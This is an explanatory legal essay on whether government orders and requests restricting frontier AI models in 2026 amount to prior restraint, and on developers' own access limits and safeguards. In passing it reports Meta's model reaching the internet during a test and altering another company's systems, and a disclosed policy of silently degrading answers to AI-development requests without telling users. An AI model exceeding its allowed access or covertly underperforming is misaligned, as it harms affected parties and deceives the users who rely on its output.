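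The government would reply that it had regulated a service based on its function. It would cite *Corley* to argue that a rule about finding and exploiting software flaws is content-neutral, and *TikTok v. Garland* to argue that Fable 5's popularity does not require a stricter test.

That reply is strong as an argument about cybersecurity. But the order also stopped people from using Fable 5 for letters, translations and legal briefs, none of which had worried anyone. That breadth would be a problem even under intermediate scrutiny, since the dispute ended with a narrower measure, a filter aimed at one kind of request.

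The government could fairly answer that the filter did not exist on 12 June and that it had to do something in the meantime. The strength of that answer depends on disputed facts. If officials spent hours asking for a fix and Anthropic refused, a temporary shutdown looks much more reasonable. If Anthropic is right that older models could already do the same things, the shutdown stopped a great deal of lawful use and prevented very little harm.

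### Permission without rules

If the First Amendment covers people's use of a hosted model, the order was a prior restraint, even though the models had already been public for three days. The *Saturday Press* had also been publishing before a judge restrained its future issues, and Lutnick's order applied to every future answer to a foreign user. The order was an administrative one requiring permission, and nobody had found that Anthropic had broken any law. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

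As a licensing scheme, the order had most of the faults that courts have condemned. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but the House members who wrote on 18 June still had to ask what criteria would apply, how long a decision would take, and who would make it. The mayor in *Lakewood* at least acted under a published ordinance. "Is informed" letters also go through fewer checks than ordinary export licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review.

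Anthropic had both models back in less than three weeks, a short delay by the usual standards. The Supreme Court has let Chicago take up to 28 days to decide on a park permit. But Chicago's officials had to meet that deadline, whereas the order against Anthropic could have lasted indefinitely. *Freedman* would also have required the government to go to a judge promptly and justify the restraint, and here a customer had to start the lawsuit. The order lasted longer than the 15 days for which courts had restrained the *New York Times* when the Supreme Court ruled in the Pentagon Papers case, and no judge examined the evidence in that time.

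In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the case that the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. That makes sense when the harm could be serious and officials have only hours to decide. It supports an emergency order lasting a few days, followed by a hearing, but it does not explain why nobody arranged one.

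Secrecy made the order harder to contest. The public learned of it from Anthropic and could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. The commentator speechmap notes in *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that no public record exists of what the two sides demanded and offered before 30 June. The government had a good reason to keep the details of the bypass private, since attackers could have used them. But it could have published the legal standard and shown a judge the rest in private, since courts already review classified evidence this way. In August, senators were still complaining about the lack of transparency (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

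The order also applied to only one company. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. A federal judge ruled in August that it had done so to punish the company for criticising it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*), but a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case in September.

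None of this proves that the Commerce Department was retaliating. Amazon's report gave officials a reason to look at Fable 5 in particular, and they lifted the order fairly quickly once Anthropic changed its safeguards. But the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's ink tax without proof of a bad motive, and the power to order one company's best product withdrawn by private letter is a much greater threat than that tax was.

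Kessler seemed to see that as an advantage. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he told Congress the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, given that the June executive order was only voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary route.

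## When does a government request become a restraint?

The Commerce Department had to issue a written order to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. Officials can often get the same result by asking, and if the company agrees, there is no order for a judge to review. American courts treat a request as a restraint on speech when officials back it with a threat, even an implied one. A plaintiff has to prove both that there was a threat and that the company gave in to it instead of following its own judgment.

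### Notices to a book wholesaler

In 1956 Rhode Island's legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members could not ban a book or fine anyone. They sent at least 35 notices to Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler that supplied several New York publishers' paperbacks to most of the state. The notices listed books the members thought unfit for readers under 18, including *Peyton Place*. The members thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation, reminded it that they could recommend prosecutions, and sent their lists to the police. An officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm pulled the books and returned unsold copies.

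Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held, with one dissent, that the commission was running a system of prior restraint without any of the necessary safeguards. The state argued that the commission only gave advice. Justice Brennan replied that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. He left room for officials to consult a distributor privately if they are genuinely helping him obey the law.

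The publishers could sue even though the notices had gone to a wholesaler. Brennan saw that a wholesaler who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court over them. A website that hosts other people's model weights is in much the same position, and might drop one model at an official's request rather than pay for a lawsuit.

### Persuasion and coercion

In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, after the shooting and told them she would be less interested in their breaches of state insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. Vullo also urged the banks and insurers she supervised to consider whether dealing with the NRA could harm their reputations.

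In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticise a group and press others to shun it. She may not do anything that people could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider four factors, none of which is decisive:

1. the official's choice of words and tone;
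2. her regulatory authority over the recipient;
3. whether the recipient perceived a threat;
4. whether she referred to adverse consequences.

Justice Sotomayor wrote that the more direct an official's authority over someone is, the less free that person will feel to ignore the official's request. She added that an inducement, such as an offer to overlook violations, can be as coercive as a threat.

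Despite the NRA's victory, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from paying damages, because earlier cases had not clearly shown that her conduct was unlawful. That immunity would not stop a developer from seeking an injunction against a continuing threat.

### Proving that officials caused the decision

Less than a month after *Vullo*, the Court made such injunctions harder to obtain. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The lower courts had found that some officials probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether any official had been coercive.

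Justice Barrett reasoned that the platforms had their own incentives to moderate posts, since they had begun before most of the official contacts and often used their own judgment afterwards. Each plaintiff therefore had to link a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's decision about that plaintiff's speech and, to get an injunction, show that this would probably happen again. The record of more than 26,000 pages did not meet these requirements. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought one plaintiff had clearly proved her case, and he warned that officials who coerce people with enough sophistication may now get away with it.

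*Murthy* is a serious obstacle for anyone challenging a decision to withhold a model, because AI developers also have their own reasons to withhold models. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to selected partners, though no official had told it to. If officials had asked for the same limit a week earlier, an outsider would have found it very hard to prove that the request caused it.

### The agency and the professors

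The closest precedent for the current dispute also involves the National Security Agency (NSA) and cryptography. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the mid-1970s it had very little competition from academics. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members might break the arms-export rules by presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting. The agency said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer still worried about two of Martin Hellman's students, who were due to speak at a symposium that October. Hellman, who had tenure, read their papers while they stood beside him.

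The following year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application for a cipher by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. After a public outcry, it lifted the order within months. Justice Department lawyers had meanwhile advised that the export rules were presumptively unconstitutional as applied to such research. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, wanted Congress to give him authority over cryptography papers, but he agreed to talk to the researchers first.

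The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its members came mainly from academic and professional societies, and the agency's top lawyer also took part. In February 1981 they proposed a trial of voluntary review, which was to work as follows:

- The agency would define the sensitive subjects as narrowly as it could and invite authors to send in their manuscripts before publication.
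- It would reply promptly and explain any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The agency's director would choose two members, and the President's science adviser would choose three from a list drawn up by the head of the National Academy of Sciences.
- The committee could only make recommendations, and the author could publish whatever it said.

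Davida, who was a member, dissented from any restraint on academic work. But the final rule makes this scheme hard to attack under the First Amendment. The author gets reasons and an independent opinion, and can refuse. Inman came closer to pressure in January 1982. By then deputy director of the CIA, he told a scientific meeting that researchers in other fields might face stricter controls by law if they rejected voluntary review. But he was predicting what Congress might do, and could not impose the controls himself.

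Congress did not make review compulsory, and while some authors submitted their papers, many never did. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from 1977 and then a Xerox researcher. Xerox agreed, but John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, obtained a copy and posted it online. When a company employs the author, its agreement to a government request can stop the author from publishing even if the author never agreed.

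### Voluntary testing before release

The American programme for testing AI models before release, based on President Trump's executive order of June 2026, is also formally voluntary. The public knows little about how it works. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls it "voluntary in name only", because a company that does not take part may face export controls. The June order against Anthropic and Kessler's warning to Congress in July make that a reasonable fear.

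According to MacCarthy, the programme apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because the chipmaker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies campaigned for them. He thinks the exclusion makes no sense as safety policy. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, which would apparently avoid review.

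The exclusion is easier to defend as constitutional caution, whatever its motive. Posting weights is a form of publishing, so pressure to withhold them would resemble the pressure in *Bantam Books* more closely than pressure over hosted access does. MacCarthy would instead have Congress require review of every model and ban those that fail. He says the ban could be enforced through cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face. His plan would be a licensing scheme and would need the usual safeguards.

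The government may already be imposing something like a restraint. VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He identifies no source, model or legal power, and he may be counting the two models from June. If officials can reject a model, the programme is not voluntary for developers whose models fail.

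### The pause in cryptography research

On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other federal offices said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to keep both their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

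Neither statement mentions a pause. That part of the story rests on unnamed sources:

- The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, as retold by Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.
- Two people told Reuters that Google had also paused, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which reprinted the story. One of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October.
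- VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.
- The Reuters sources added that the agency has shown companies draft rules. These would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

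The NSA probably did make a request, since several independent reports describe the same one, but what it asked for is less certain. Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattice cryptography, the basis of some newer encryption standards, on 30 November, well into its reported pause. The request may not have covered that work, or the company may have finished it earlier.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, is the best-known critic of slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes coordination with the security agencies and accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a weakness, but objects to slowing discovery itself. It argues that cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried and failed to break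 it, and that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a firm that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography, but many researchers without that interest would say the same.

Her distinction between withholding a finished paper and stopping the research fits the First Amendment badly. She can accept withholding the paper, but courts treat a government order to do so with the most suspicion. An order to stop looking for weaknesses might do more damage to science, but the government could argue that running a model on a mathematical problem is conduct, and that there is no speech until somebody writes up a result. A court might not accept that argument if the government stopped the work to prevent the paper.

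Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument approvingly in their joint statement. Endorsing the case against stopping is slightly odd for companies that have willingly stopped their research, and is some evidence that at least one of them would prefer to continue.

### What happened to a company that refused

How a company interprets a government request depends partly on what happened to the last company that refused one. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract. According to Phillips's *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security*, they fell out that autumn because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic ruled out its use for autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, and President Trump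 told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk in March.

Anthropic filed two challenges on 9 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). It claimed in a federal trial court in San Francisco that the government was punishing it for protected speech. In the federal appeals court in Washington, it contested the Pentagon's use of a separate law on supply-chain risks in procurement.

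The government may not punish someone for speech, even by using a power it lawfully holds. A plaintiff generally has to show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech caused the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The parties mainly disputed why the government acted. Officials said they objected to the limits Anthropic put on its product, and a customer can surely refuse to buy for that reason. But the Pentagon did more than stop buying. Phillips notes that the statute behind the San Francisco case exists to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and that officials had previously applied it only to foreign companies. Phillips also notes that the Pentagon kept using Claude in operations after calling it a threat. Trump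 had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT WOKE COMPANY" in posts that the company quoted in its complaint. This suggests that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its views.

The San Francisco court first suspended the sanctions and then, in August, ruled that they were unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by 2–1. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

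Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations under different laws, but they leave developers poorly protected. If a company's continuing control over its own model counts as a security risk, the Pentagon could call nearly every developer that sells hosted access a risk, and cite that risk as a neutral reason for sanctions it actually imposed out of anger. EFF, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that the government used the sanctions to tell other companies to do as it wished or expect the same treatment.

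### Applying *Vullo* to the pause

Nobody has published the NSA's request, so any judgment about it has to be provisional.

| Factor | What is known or reported | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | Reporters say the agency "asked"; the wording is secret | Persuasion, weakly |
| Authority | The agency does not license models, but it belongs to the Pentagon and works with officials who can restrict them | Coercion |
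| Perception | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defends the government's role; researchers are frustrated | Differs by company |
| Consequences | No report of a threat; draft rules are circulating | Unclear |

The NSA's lack of formal power over AI companies would not settle whether its request was a restraint, since the Rhode Island commission had none either. Its position inside the Pentagon matters more. Hegseth, who oversees the agency, had blacklisted Anthropic months before, so its request could come across as a threat in a way that one from an unrelated civilian agency would not. The government would answer that the NSA had no part in that dispute, and that officials could never ask for anything if one agency's misconduct turned every later request into a threat.

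That objection is fair against an automatic rule, but *Vullo* requires courts to consider context, and the context differs between the companies. According to Geo News, Altman said on a podcast that who sees such findings, and when, is a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". A court would take that as strong evidence that OpenAI agreed with the request, though it also suggests that he thought the government had already decided. Anthropic had lost its two best models to an export order in June and was still fighting the Pentagon in court when the pause reportedly began. A reasonable company in that position could easily perceive an unspoken threat. On the present evidence, Anthropic would have a plausible coercion claim and OpenAI a weak one.

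The government also can't easily present the request as help with obeying the law, the kind of private consultation that Brennan allowed. No known American law forbids a company to look for weaknesses in a cipher. Officials also couldn't readily have obtained a court order against publication. Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case requires immediate damage, and both the agency and the companies have said there is no immediate threat. The officials' best reply is that the threat is small *because* the methods are secret. That might justify an order against publishing a working attack, but hardly one that stopped all research on the subject.

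### If the developer agrees

A developer that willingly accepts a request has no First Amendment claim. The companies sound willing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the administration issuing coordinated statements on 5 December. In the administration's statement, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminds developers of commitments they made in a "White House Accord". Other people may still lose something when a developer complies, and their chances in court vary.

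A company's own researchers would struggle to challenge a government request, because an employer may ordinarily decide what its staff work on and publish, whether or not an official suggested it. A researcher at OpenAI who wanted to release a result would first have to prove that the government had coerced the company. A university cryptographer who had co-written a paper with the company's staff would have a better case, because the request would hold up her own speech, as the notices in Rhode Island held up the publishers' books.

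Customers also have a grievance. A cryptographer who pays for Claude and uses it to test a new cipher may find that the model now refuses. Under *Murthy*, she would have to show that the government caused the refusal, which would be difficult because Anthropic has given its own reasons for the new safeguards. She also could not rely on a general right to hear what the company might have discovered. Justice Barrett called a similar theory "startlingly broad" and required a listener to have a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A customer who had lost a particular tool would come closer to meeting that requirement than someone merely curious about the findings.

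A plaintiff might not have to prove a threat. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court said that government can be responsible for a private decision if it gave "significant encouragement". The appeals court in *Murthy* relied partly on that idea before the Supreme Court reversed it on standing. If the NSA supervises the small team that may continue the research, as the *New York Times* reported, the agency starts to look like a participant in the companies' decisions. But courts have found encouragement harder to define than coercion, and the plaintiff would still need standing.

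All of these people would find a formal rule easier to challenge. If the government adopted the draft requirement for security clearances, a foreign mathematician at an American company could point to the rule that excluded her instead of guessing why her employer had moved her to other work. One source in the Geo News report said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. Those who live in the United States would have about as clear a First Amendment complaint as anyone in the dispute.

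## Does a developer's own decision to withhold a model raise a free expression problem?

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to partners it had picked. Neither decision was a prior restraint, because the First Amendment limits government and the companies acted on their own. The amendment is more likely to protect such a choice than to forbid it. But a company can limit what people can write or find out without breaking any law, and scholars of social media have fairly detailed ideas about how companies should use that power.

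### A private company's channels

The Supreme Court applied the state action rule strictly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York State requires cable operators to set aside channels that anyone may use for free, first come, first served. New York City had chosen a private non-profit, MNN, to run Manhattan's channels. DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez made a film about MNN's alleged neglect of East Harlem. MNN showed it, received complaints about its content, and later suspended both producers from all its services. Five justices held that the producers had no First Amendment claim because MNN was not a state actor.

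The Court listed three ways in which a private body can become a state actor. It may perform a function that traditionally only governments have performed, the government may compel it to act, or it may act jointly with the government. A licence, a government contract or heavy regulation is not enough. The four dissenters thought MNN had taken the city's place when it agreed to run a public forum for the city.

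A Harvard Law Review comment on *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) describes the holding as narrow but the reasoning about property as broad. The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* criticises the decision for putting property interests above speech. That criticism is reasonable for channels the law reserves for the public, but it has less force against an AI developer, which built its model with its own money and never promised to serve everyone. Even the dissenters' argument would not help someone Anthropic refused.

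Governments have not traditionally supplied language models, so the first route doesn't apply. Compulsion depends on whether officials pressed the company. Joint action could arise under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which sets the rules for security professionals who want fewer blocks on their work. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for the highest level of access "in collaboration with the US government", so someone turned away could argue that officials took part in the decision. A court would then consider how large a part they took. Anthropic probably wouldn't become a state actor if an official merely offered an opinion, but it probably would if the official had a veto. A rejected applicant may never learn how much say officials had.

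### Could a law force a release?

If the First Amendment does not stop a developer from withholding a model, a legislature might try to. Florida and Texas tried something similar in 2021, when they passed laws limiting the power of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But it explained that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they choose what to show in their main feeds, and that Texas could not override those choices to get a better balance of views.

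The Court's test, drawn from older cases, is that an order to carry somebody else's speech raises a First Amendment problem if and only if the company is itself expressing something that the order would alter or disrupt. Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from politicians it had criticised, and Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admit a group whose message they didn't want. But California could make a shopping mall allow leafleting, and Congress could make law schools admit military recruiters, because the mall and the schools were not expressing anything by letting people in.

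A law requiring Anthropic to sell Mythos to every paying customer would look more like the shopping mall case. New customers would get the same model that Apple gets, so the law would not change what the model produces. Justice Thomas, who agreed only with the result in *Moody*, wants lower courts to consider the old rule that common carriers, such as railways, must serve everyone. That rule would not settle the question, because carriers could traditionally refuse dangerous goods.

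A law that required a model to answer questions its developer had trained it to decline would be closer to the newspaper case. The developer could cite *Moody*, where it made no difference that platforms accept nearly all posts and reject only a few. But a chatbot writes an answer for one person, while a feed compiles posts by many, and the Court suggested that private messaging might be treated differently from a feed. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reads the decision as covering only moderation under a platform's published guidelines. On that reading, a developer would have to show that its usage policy is the same kind of document as those guidelines.

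Justice Barrett reasoned that if people decide to exclude posts about a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their choice even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about platform owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove hateful content, because perhaps no human has then chosen to exclude any particular view. Her doubt matters because only five justices, including her, joined the part of the opinion that applied the test to feeds.

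Anthropic's filters fall between Barrett's two examples. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the new filters detect topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model. People chose those subjects, and a classifier, a program that sorts requests, determines which requests fall within them. "Cybersecurity" is much more definite than "hateful". If the model instead declines a request on its own judgment, based on general values it learned in training, the case is closer to the one that troubled Barrett.

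Claiming that a safety filter is speech is also awkward for a developer. Anthropic blocks help with break-ins because it wants to prevent them, not to express an opinion. To win, a developer might have to argue that the model's answers are the developer's own expression, and a lawyer for someone harmed by an answer could then use that argument against the developer.

The government's reason for a release law would also matter. The Court had earlier upheld a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, because Congress wanted to keep those stations in business and was not trying to change the mix of opinions. A law that made a dominant developer serve its competitors on equal terms would therefore have a better chance of being upheld than one that made models more conservative or more liberal. If a state tried to make a company publish its model weights, the company would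 have a stronger argument based on property than on speech. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so a government that destroys one by disclosing it may have to compensate the owner, which would be very expensive for the weights of a leading model.

### Companies as governors

Since the law mostly leaves the decision to the company, the remaining argument is about how the company should make it. The legal scholar Kate Klonick studied that question for social media in *The New Governors* (2018), partly by interviewing people who had worked on the big platforms' early rules. She found that the companies had moved from loose standards to detailed rulebooks, trained staff to apply them, and revised them when the press, governments or users complained. The result resembled a legal system, except that users had no vote and few ways to hold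 the companies to account.

Some of this applies to AI. A few companies make the most capable models, and they tend to restrict the same subjects. Anthropic limited Mythos in early April 2026, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026). A researcher who is unhappy with one company's restrictions may find similar ones at the next. The rules are also hard to see from outside, since users learn that a filter has caught a request but not exactly what the filter covers.

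Withholding a model differs from deleting a post on a platform because the user loses much less. Deletion removes something she has already written and cuts her off from its readers, while a developer that declines to supply a model leaves her free to write whatever she likes and publish it anywhere. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to improve her essay on how a virus spreads, and a biology filter passes the request to a weaker model. She still has her essay and all her readers. She has lost some help with the prose, which she can probably get from another model.

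In its response to the June 2026 export order, EFF directed its legal argument at the government. It criticised Anthropic mainly for adding to public anxiety by at first calling Mythos too dangerous to release. EFF's claim that "freedom of expression requires access to these tools" would, taken literally, count against Anthropic's own restrictions too. But treating the two differently is sensible, because someone who can't get a particular tool from one supplier has a weaker grievance than someone whom the state forbids to use it.

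The two grievances sometimes overlap. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) that speech regulation now involves governments, speakers and the companies that run digital infrastructure, rather than just governments and speakers. Governments increasingly regulate speakers by pressuring the companies, which can lead to what he calls digital prior restraint, where material is blocked before any judge has considered it. Companies also govern users on their own initiative, often without notice, reasons or a hearing, and Balkin thinks they owe users something like due process.

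Balkin's triangle fits a developer less well than it fits Facebook. Facebook's users write the posts, whereas a model's words come from the developer's product, so the developer is partly a supplier of infrastructure and partly something like an author. That gives it a better reason to choose what the model will produce, but it also means that a company that slanted its model's answers towards its own politics would influence users more directly than one that deleted some of their posts.

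### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. The model could continue a piece of text in convincing English, and the company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a paper and a much smaller version, and said it would discuss the strategy publicly again within six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

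Some researchers thought the danger was overblown and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. They had difficulty arguing this because the evidence was inside the model that OpenAI would not release. Four research organisations got access to the full version, and everybody else had to rely on what those four and OpenAI reported. In August, two computer science graduates from Brown University released their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

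Hardly anyone lost a means of expression during the nine months OpenAI withheld the model, since very few people had ever used one like it. The decision instead hindered people who wanted to check OpenAI's claim about the danger. The same problem arises whenever a company withholds something it says is dangerous. Of the effects of withholding, this one most resembles censorship, because it weakens public debate about the decision to withhold. OpenAI reduced the problem by giving reasons, giving some outsiders access, and setting a date to review the decision.

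### Selected partners

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted on 7 April 2026, was far more capable. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and adds more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

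The programmer Simon Willison, who is not affiliated with Anthropic, thought the restriction was justified. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he cited the thousands of serious flaws the model had already found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The effect on free expression was again modest. People could still use Anthropic's other models to write and look things up, and they mainly lost the ability to search for flaws. Independent security researchers lost more, because they take part in their field by publishing what they find.

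Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Fable 5 launched for the general public less than three months after the restriction.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic now withholds abilities instead of a whole model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can pay to use Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, its safeguards send many questions to less capable models, in most applications Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos is open to vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through separate programmes.

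For most users, this is a large improvement on the Mythos Preview approach. A novelist or an accountant gets the best model the company sells to the public, and somebody with a question about viruses usually gets an answer, though from a weaker model. The burden falls on people whose ordinary work looks like an attack. A security researcher has to prove who she is, describe her work and accept security conditions to get past the filters. Individuals can apply only for the lowest of three levels. The process can be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa in the spring, when there was only one level, described being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon.

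Two of Anthropic's published grounds for refusal could affect expression more than they seem to. The company considers the legal environment an applicant works in, including the risk that somebody could compel access. This is a sensible precaution against a government seizing the tool, but it could also exclude a security researcher who protects journalists' phones in an authoritarian country, because of the government she is protecting them from. A person who needs to stay anonymous will also hesitate to apply, since Anthropic's *Identity verification* explains that an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds applicants' identity documents and selfies.

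Anthropic also reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" any approval. The Supreme Court worried about a similar power in *Lakewood*, where newspapers that needed the mayor's permission every year had reason not to offend him. A researcher whose work depends on Mythos may hesitate to publish a harsh account of its safeguards. There is no sign that Anthropic has punished anyone this way, but the First Amendment would not stop it from doing so. The producers in *Halleck* lost their access after making a film about the organisation that controlled it.

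#### The limit users could not see

Anthropic's worst mistake so far was to hide a limit from users. When it launched Fable 5 in June, the system card disclosed that the model would detect requests for help in developing frontier language models and become less effective, without notifying the user. Researchers objected. On 11 June, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) relayed a *Wired* report that the company had apologised and would make the limit visible. Under the revised system card, these requests go to an Opus model and users are told which model answered. Customers who connect their own software to Fable are told the reason for the refusal.

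A user who meets an open refusal can go elsewhere, but one who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer has no reason to, and may publish a mistake because of it. A note in a system card more than 300 pages long is poor notice to someone in the middle of a task. The subject made the problem worse, because the limit also hampers Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic explained that it did not want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. That may well be true, but no outsider can tell how much this concern counted and how much competitive advantage did. Willison welcomed the change and wanted the company to drop this category of refusals altogether.

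### What users could fairly ask for

Civil liberties groups and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles for social media in 2018 and revised them in 2021. A platform that follows them publishes figures on what it removes, tells each affected user which rule they broke and how the company detected it, and lets them appeal to someone who had no part in the first decision. It also discloses when a government was involved. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are more general. They ask every company to respect human rights whatever its government does and call for complaint procedures that are accessible, predictable and transparent.

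Neither document is binding, and neither gives a reason to prefer release. International law protects the freedom to seek and receive information, so a company following the UN principles should count a blocked answer as a harm. It should also count the harm to hospital patients whose records or treatment an attacker might disrupt with an unrestricted model. The principles are more useful for deciding how to withhold something than whether to withhold it.

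Applied to AI, the two documents support demands that developers publish their criteria, give reasons for their decisions and allow appeals. The GPT-2 and Mythos cases suggest two more demands: that developers give independent researchers access and set a date for reconsidering each limit. Anthropic already meets some of these demands.

| Demand | Anthropic's published practice for Fable and Mythos |
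|---|---|
| Criteria | Lists five broad grounds for refusing an applicant, without saying how it weighs them |
| Reasons | Tells users when a filter diverts a request; promises applicants a decision but not the reasons for it |
| Appeal | Lets approved security users report a mistaken block; mentions appeals over identity checks; sets out no appeal in the programme's rules for a refused application |
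| Researcher access | Accepts individual security researchers at the lowest level only |
| Time limits | Aims to answer applications within seven business days; gives no date for reviewing the limits themselves |

In a September letter to a customer, Anthropic (2026) mentions the form for reporting mistaken blocks and says it uses these reports to refine its safeguards. It also says some work, such as developing ransomware, stays blocked regardless of a customer's status.

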